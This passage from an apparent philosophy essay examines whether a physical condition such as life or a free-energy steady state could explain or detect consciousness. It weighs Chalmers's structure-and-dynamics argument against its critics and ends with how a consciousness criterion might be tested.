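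In the best-known functionalist argument, which David Chalmers developed in 1995, a surgeon replaces someone's neurons one at a time with silicon devices. Each device responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so the person goes on talking and behaving as before. Replacing one neuron seems unlikely to end their experience, and it seems odd that the experience could fade while the person kept describing it in the same words. Functionalists conclude that the silicon brain would be conscious.

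Ned Block objects that this begs the question. If experience depends on living neurons, it would change as they disappeared, and the person might not notice, because experience can change without seeming to. Peter Godfrey-Smith objects on practical grounds that silicon parts could never behave exactly like neurons, because metabolism, electric fields and fine timing all affect what neurons do. His objection supports the weak claim about life but not the strong one. If someone built perfect replacements, a supporter of the weak claim should accept that the person who received them was still conscious. A supporter of the strong claim could deny this, but would have to explain why the person's own reports no longer counted as evidence.

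Machines can already take over a good deal of the body's self-maintenance without any obvious loss of experience. People on dialysis are awake and talking while a machine regulates their blood, and some people live with mechanical hearts. A biological naturalist can reply that the patient's neurons still maintain themselves. That is true, but the reply depends on the cell's survival rather than the person's, and it is less clear why a neuron's need to survive should make anything matter to the person.

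### Machines that maintain themselves

Engineers might also try to give machines something at stake. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) recommend building machines around the need to persist. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" for programs that can't be separated from their hardware. If each chip is slightly different and learns settings that work only for itself, what it has learned is lost when the chip fails. Such machines could also save energy by moving less data. Ororbia and Friston report that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on it.

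A system can be mortal in Hinton's sense without being precarious. A chip with unique settings can sit in a drawer for years without doing anything to preserve them. Pezzulo and Levin recommend principles that come closer to life, including growing from active components and continuously rebuilding abilities, but they write about intelligence, not experience.

A robot could acquire the features of an organism gradually. It might first find its own electricity, then avoid damage and replace worn parts from a stock of spares. Seth accepts that such a robot could have real homeostasis, but says it wouldn't be autopoietic. If its successors also mined metal, made all their own parts and rebuilt the machinery that made them, they would have constraint closure, and their parts would need continual replacement, as a cell's do. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, argues that hybrids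 of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made from.

Seth can accept a conscious robot like this, because he says only that conscious AI would have to be alive in some relevant sense, and he leaves open what counts as living. But if people decided that the robot was alive because it seemed conscious, nothing could disprove the claim that every conscious system is alive. To keep the claim testable, a biological naturalist has to define life first, perhaps in terms of self-production, then apply that definition to the robot and accept the result.

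Chandaria and colleagues warn that anyone who builds an artificial organism may create something that can suffer. Builders could calculate how many hours such a robot had left, as with the bacterium, but they would need another way to find out whether running low felt bad to it.

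## Could any such physics explain experience?

Suppose researchers found a physical condition that every conscious being met and nothing else did. They could then tell whether a robot with a failing battery felt anything, but they might still not know why meeting the condition feels like something. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that no physical description could tell them why. If he is right, adding more physical conditions to a theory of steady states and boundaries would not make it explain experience.

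### Structure and dynamics

In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002), Chalmers reasons as follows:

1. Physical descriptions characterise the world in terms of structure and dynamics.
2. Whatever anyone can deduce from such a description is itself a truth about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody can deduce truths about experience from a physical description.

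"Structure" covers where things are in space and time. It also covers quantities such as mass and charge, which physicists define by an abstract range of values and by the effects of having one value rather than another. "Dynamics" covers how these change. Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on physics being finished, because he expects future theories to introduce new structures with new dynamics, as relativity and quantum mechanics did.

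Chalmers supports the claim about experience with thought experiments. In one, he imagines a zombie, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. A zombie with a bad tooth would hold its jaw and ring the dentist, but it would feel no pain. Chalmers claims only that this idea contains no contradiction, even on reflection. He doesn't think zombies exist, or that they could exist under our laws of nature. But if someone could deduce experience from the physical facts, the idea of a zombie would be contradictory. In another thought experiment, from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn a fact that she couldn't have worked out from the physical facts.

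The argument so far is about explanation. Chalmers also argues that if zombies are conceivable, they are possible, and that if they are possible, experience is something over and above the physical world. Many philosophers accept the conclusion about explanation but not this further one.

### What follows from a steady state

The steady-state density of the three beads is structure, since it assigns a probability to each arrangement, and their flow is dynamics. From these, a theorist can deduce the correlation between the end beads, the synchronisation map and the free energy. Each result is another probability, position or rate of change. The Markov blanket is a pattern of independence among the probabilities, so it is structure too. A brain has vastly more variables, but the deductions are of the same kind. Nested blankets, models that include themselves and comparisons between futures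 are also arrangements of states and ways they change.

The free energy principle describes less than ordinary physics does, because a probability density over states doesn't specify what they are states of. Voltages in a circuit could have the same density and flow as beads in syrup. A duplicate of someone's statistics therefore needn't be a physical duplicate. Biological naturalists may think zombies are impossible and still deny that a circuit with a person's statistics would feel anything. So even if Chalmers's argument fails against physics as a whole, a similar argument could succeed against the free energy principle.

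Friston and colleagues accept part of this in their 2020 paper, writing that a system's two information geometries give it "only computational properties". But terms such as "belief" and "inference" can make the gap between computation and experience look smaller than it is. Chalmers illustrates the problem with the word "representation". In one sense, a system represents a wall if it responds to the wall appropriately. Physics can explain that, but it doesn't follow that the system experiences a wall. In another sense, a system represents a wall if it has an experience as of a wall. Experience then follows trivially, but physics hasn't explained the representation. The inner bead has a belief about the outer one only in something like the first sense.

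Chalmers's opponents disagree with him in different places:

| Position | What its supporters deny |
|---|---|
| Illusionism, and the view that "conscious" just means having certain abilities | That facts about experience go beyond structure and dynamics |
| Identity theory | That a fact must be nonphysical if nobody can deduce it from physics |
| Russellian monism | That structure and dynamics are all there is to physical things |
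| Dualism | None of the argument |

The second step is also disputed on technical grounds. Chalmers elsewhere defines spatial terms by the experiences that space causes. If "distance" means whatever normally causes experiences of distance, then a statement about the distance between two beads already implies something about experience. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers argue that this makes Chalmers's claim trivially false. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, answers that a small change to the claim avoids the problem. The change seems fair, because nobody hoped to explain experience by using spatial terms that are already defined by it.

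### The vitalist's mistake

Vitalists believed that living things contain something beyond ordinary matter and its laws. Daniel Dennett imagines a vitalist who hears the full biological account of reproduction, metabolism, growth and repair, and objects that it still leaves out life itself. We would say nothing is left to explain. Dennett thinks Chalmers makes the same mistake about experience, and that once scientists have explained how people discriminate, remember, report and react, they will have explained consciousness.

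Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, replies that Dennett's vitalist is imaginary. Real vitalists wanted to know how a merely physical system could do what organisms do. In the 1890s, the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. He came to believe that no machine could do this. His question was about what embryos do, and biologists could answer it by finding a mechanism. The philosopher C. D. Broad was a vitalist, but he held that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, which he didn't think was true of being conscious.

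Patricia Churchland compares consciousness with heat, and Paul Churchland compares it with light. Chalmers answers that physicists have explained how heat expands metal and how light travels, and that anything their theories seem to leave out is itself experience, namely what warmth feels like or what it is like to see. Someone could insist that light has a further property, "luminescence", unrelated to experience, but there would be no reason to believe in it.

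Dennett also asks for independent evidence for experience, as one might ask a vitalist for evidence of a vital spirit. Vitalists postulated this spirit to explain how organisms behave, so they lost their reason to believe in it when biologists found a better explanation. Chalmers says that a toothache, by contrast, is itself one of the things that need explaining, and that nobody postulates it to explain something else.

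Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, argues that the analogy with vitalism has merit and that we should be sceptical of Chalmers's argument. The analogy does have some merit as a warning, because Driesch was a capable experimenter who was sure that no mechanism could exist, and he was wrong. Chalmers says that his argument doesn't rest on what he can't imagine, but it does depend on the idea of a zombie containing no hidden contradiction. People can miss contradictions for a long time, as when a mathematician works for years on a conjecture that turns out to be false. Still, the history of vitalism doesn't show where any such contradiction would be.

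### Why life may be easier than sentience

Chalmers says that deducing something from physics requires a "conceptual hook", something in the concept that a physical description could satisfy. The concept of life has one. Someone who knew the position and motion of every molecule in a forest could work out that the trees take in carbon dioxide, repair their bark and produce seeds, and it would make no sense to add that the forest might be lifeless. Chalmers thinks we can conceive of a physical duplicate of our world without experience, but not one without life.

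A steady state and a boundary aren't enough to define life, because stones, clocks and steam engines have them too. Theorists can look for further conditions among the things organisms do and stones don't, such as making their own enzymes. They may never agree on a definition, but a physical one is the right kind to look for, because these conditions all concern structure and dynamics. Adding conditions to a definition of sentience may also exclude stones and steam engines, but if Chalmers is right, we can always ask why a system that meets them all feels anything.

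Biologists got rid of vitalism without needing a definition of life. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that there are theories of how living things maintain themselves, behave, develop, reproduce and evolve. Together these theories remove any large mystery, without anyone having to say which combination of activities makes something alive.

This contrast assumes that feeling isn't part of what "alive" means. If every living thing feels, as Thompson finds plausible, biologists can explain everything a bacterium does and still leave out the fact that it feels.

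### A function that has to be felt

Solms thinks Chalmers has been looking at the wrong function. People can perceive and learn without awareness, so explaining vision or memory doesn't explain experience. But Solms thinks feeling is always conscious, asking "who ever heard of an unconscious feeling?" He infers that explaining what feeling does will also explain why there is experience.

A referee of Solms and Friston's 2018 paper objected that an account of this kind can't solve the hard problem, because the problem is why functions come with experience. Solms and Friston answered in a footnote that what it is like is "less extrinsic" to feeling than to seeing. That is true if "feeling" means something felt, but then Solms's equations haven't explained it, because they describe only the ranking of needs. If "feeling" means only that ranking, which a robot vacuum cleaner can also do, there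 can be unfelt feelings.

Solms also denies that brains produce experience. He compares asking how they do to asking how lightning causes thunder, when both are appearances of one electrical event. He thinks experience and brain activity are two appearances of one function, whose laws scientists can state abstractly. For instance, people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and this law fits both what they experience and how their synapses behave. But physicists can explain why an electrical discharge produces light and sound, whereas nobody can yet explain why the function behind short-term memory is experienced at all.

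### Identities discovered by experiment

Identity theorists say scientists could discover that pain is a certain physical process, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Mary would then have known about seeing red all along, but under a different description. On this view, zombies are conceivable but impossible, just as it was once conceivable that water wasn't H2O.

Chalmers replies that scientists have to justify the claim that two things are identical. Someone who understood the word "gene" and knew exactly how DNA behaves could work out that stretches of DNA pass on inherited characteristics, and therefore that they are genes. Someone could work out that water is H2O in a similar way. But he argues that nobody could work out from the physics of the brain that a particular process is pain, so that identity would be a basic fact that nothing explains. Elsewhere in science, he says, only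 fundamental laws are basic in this way. He concludes that identity theorists have in effect added a fundamental law and called it an identity.

He also thinks the comparison with water fails. When we imagine that water isn't H2O, we are imagining some other clear liquid in the lakes. Such a world is possible, but we have misdescribed it, because the other liquid wouldn't be water. We can't redescribe a zombie this way, because anything that feels like pain is pain, and in the zombie's world nothing feels like pain.

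Identity theorists have several answers. David Papineau thinks identities never need explaining. It makes sense to ask why people thought Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were two men, but not why they are the same man. Others say that our concepts of experience are unusual because we apply them by recognising our own states, so they would seem unconnected to physical concepts even if both referred to the same thing. These answers may well save materialism, but they don't provide the explanation that Chalmers says is missing, and some identity theorists accept this.

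A supporter of the free energy principle could take the same position and say that pain *is* a particular kind of belief updating. But this would be an extra claim, because it does not follow from a system having a steady state and a Markov blanket.

### Heaps of sand

Friston and colleagues suggest that the intuition about zombies arises because "conscious" is a vague term, like "heap". Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a heap must be more than grains of sand. Similarly, adding a little structure to an unconscious system never seems to make it conscious, so people conclude that consciousness must be more than structure and function. When people think they are imagining a zombie, they may be imagining a system that differs slightly from a conscious one.

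This is a good reply to anyone who reasons from small additions, but Chalmers doesn't. He starts with a person who is clearly conscious and asks us to imagine a physically identical duplicate who isn't, a zombie. Nobody can conceive of a grain-for-grain duplicate of a large pile of sand that isn't a heap, because once we know where all the grains are, the only question left is whether to call it a heap. If "conscious" were vague only in this way, zombies would be just as inconceivable.

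It is also debatable whether experience is vague. A patient coming round from an anaesthetic may be only dimly aware, but dim experience is still experience. It is much harder to make sense of a state in which there is neither definitely something it is like to be the patient nor definitely nothing. Perhaps such states exist and we can't picture them. But Chalmers says that fringe cases don't remove the need to explain the clear ones.

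The blog post *Consciousness semanticism* (2022) describes a more radical proposal by the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis, who thinks consciousness is like life in biology. He thinks scientists should study particular capacities, such as discriminating between stimuli or monitoring one's own thoughts, without worrying about where consciousness begins. This is sensible advice for planning experiments. But whether a dental patient is in pain doesn't seem to be a matter of convention, in the way that whether a virus is alive can be.

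### Explaining why people are puzzled

Illusionists say that experience, in the sense that raises the hard problem, doesn't exist. In their view, brains represent themselves as having it, and scientists have to explain only why they do. The closely related meta-problem of consciousness, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Someone can work on the meta-problem without being an illusionist.

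The free energy principle may be more useful here. Friston and colleagues treat puzzlement about experience as a belief about beliefs. A researcher could build a simulated agent that models its own perception, without exposing it to any human writing about consciousness, and see whether it came to treat its perceptual states as impossible to explain. If it did, the model would have reproduced this puzzlement, which itself needs explaining.

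Chalmers allows that a complete explanation of what people say about experience might remove an observer's reason to believe in it. He thinks each person would still have their own reason, because people don't learn that their tooth hurts from what they say about it. That is hard to deny, but on his view a zombie Chalmers would write the same papers for the same physical reasons. If physical causes fully explain what people write, experience seems to make no difference to the papers about it. Dualists have to accept this or say that experience affects matter. Chalmers thinks one version of the second option, in which conscious observation plays a role in quantum measurement, is worth exploring, but he doesn't especially favour it.

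If the illusionists are right, a physical definition of sentience could succeed in the same way as a physical definition of life. Theorists would have to find which functions matter, and an account of those functions would leave nothing out. But illusionists have to say that a toothache, as most people think of it, does not exist.

### What structure is made of

Physicists can describe what an electron's charge does, but not what charge is apart from its effects. Russellian monists, who take this idea from Bertrand Russell, suppose that physical properties also have an inner nature, and that this nature is experience or something that can make up experience. Chalmers takes this view seriously because it could allow experience to affect behaviour without breaking the laws of physics. Its supporters still have to explain how the inner natures of countless particles combine into a single experience,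 such as one person's toothache.

A Markov blanket could mark which particles belong together, but nested and overlapping blankets would mark far too many groups, and independence between the inside and the outside doesn't explain how the natures inside combine. The free energy principle can't supply those inner natures either. Friston and colleagues think structural realism is the best way to treat their two geometries, meaning that they take the mathematical relations seriously without committing themselves to what stands in those relations. A Russellian monist could accept every equation and still say that what stands in the relations is the part that matters.

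Mindt (2021), in *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal*, objects that Chalmers considers only extrinsic structure and dynamics. Drawing partly on integrated information theory, Mindt proposes that intrinsic structure and dynamics also exist and might explain experience. But the theory measures constraints between a system's parts, which are still relations, and Chalmers could ask why they feel like anything. Integrated information theorists partly avoid this question by starting from experience and working back to physics, but then they assume the connection between the two.

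### Telling which systems are conscious

Chemists used litmus to identify acids long before they knew what made something an acid. Litmus gave them a criterion, a test that sorts cases correctly, without an explanation. A physical condition could be a criterion for consciousness in the same way, even if Chalmers is right that physical accounts alone can't explain experience.

Chemists could check litmus against other signs of acidity, such as a sour taste or fizzing on chalk, but consciousness researchers mostly have to rely on what people report. They could wake sleepers at random moments, ask what they had just been experiencing, and check whether the condition was present only when they had something to report. They would have to choose the variables and the threshold in advance, then test them on new people. Drugs that leave people unresponsive but dreaming are especially useful because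 they separate experience from behaviour. Reports aren't perfect, since a sleeper may forget a dream on waking.

Suppose an index is high in 95 per cent of people who report an experience and in 5 per cent of those who report none. If a fifth of unresponsive patients are conscious, a high reading raises the probability that a given patient is conscious from 20 to 83 per cent. This assumes that the index is wrong as often in patients as in the people used to test it. Such an assumption is reasonable for a patient with a fairly intact brain but risky for an octopus, and there is almost nothing to base it on for a computer. Every human volunteer is alive, has neurons and performs complicated computations, so even a perfect record in humans wouldn't show which of these the criterion depends on.

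Even a perfect correlation between the physical condition and experience wouldn't show why the criterion works. An identity theorist would say the two were the same thing, and a dualist would say a law of nature connected them. Both views predict the same correlation, so observing it can't favour either.

Wiese and Friston, in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, hope to go beyond correlation. They recommend looking for correlates both in how neural activity changes and in the probabilities it encodes, which they think improves the prospects of a computational explanation. Such an explanation might show why orange looks more like red than like green, or why several features of consciousness tend to occur together. Chalmers accepts that an account of physical processing may provide most of a theory of human consciousness, but he would still ask why orange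 looks like anything at all.
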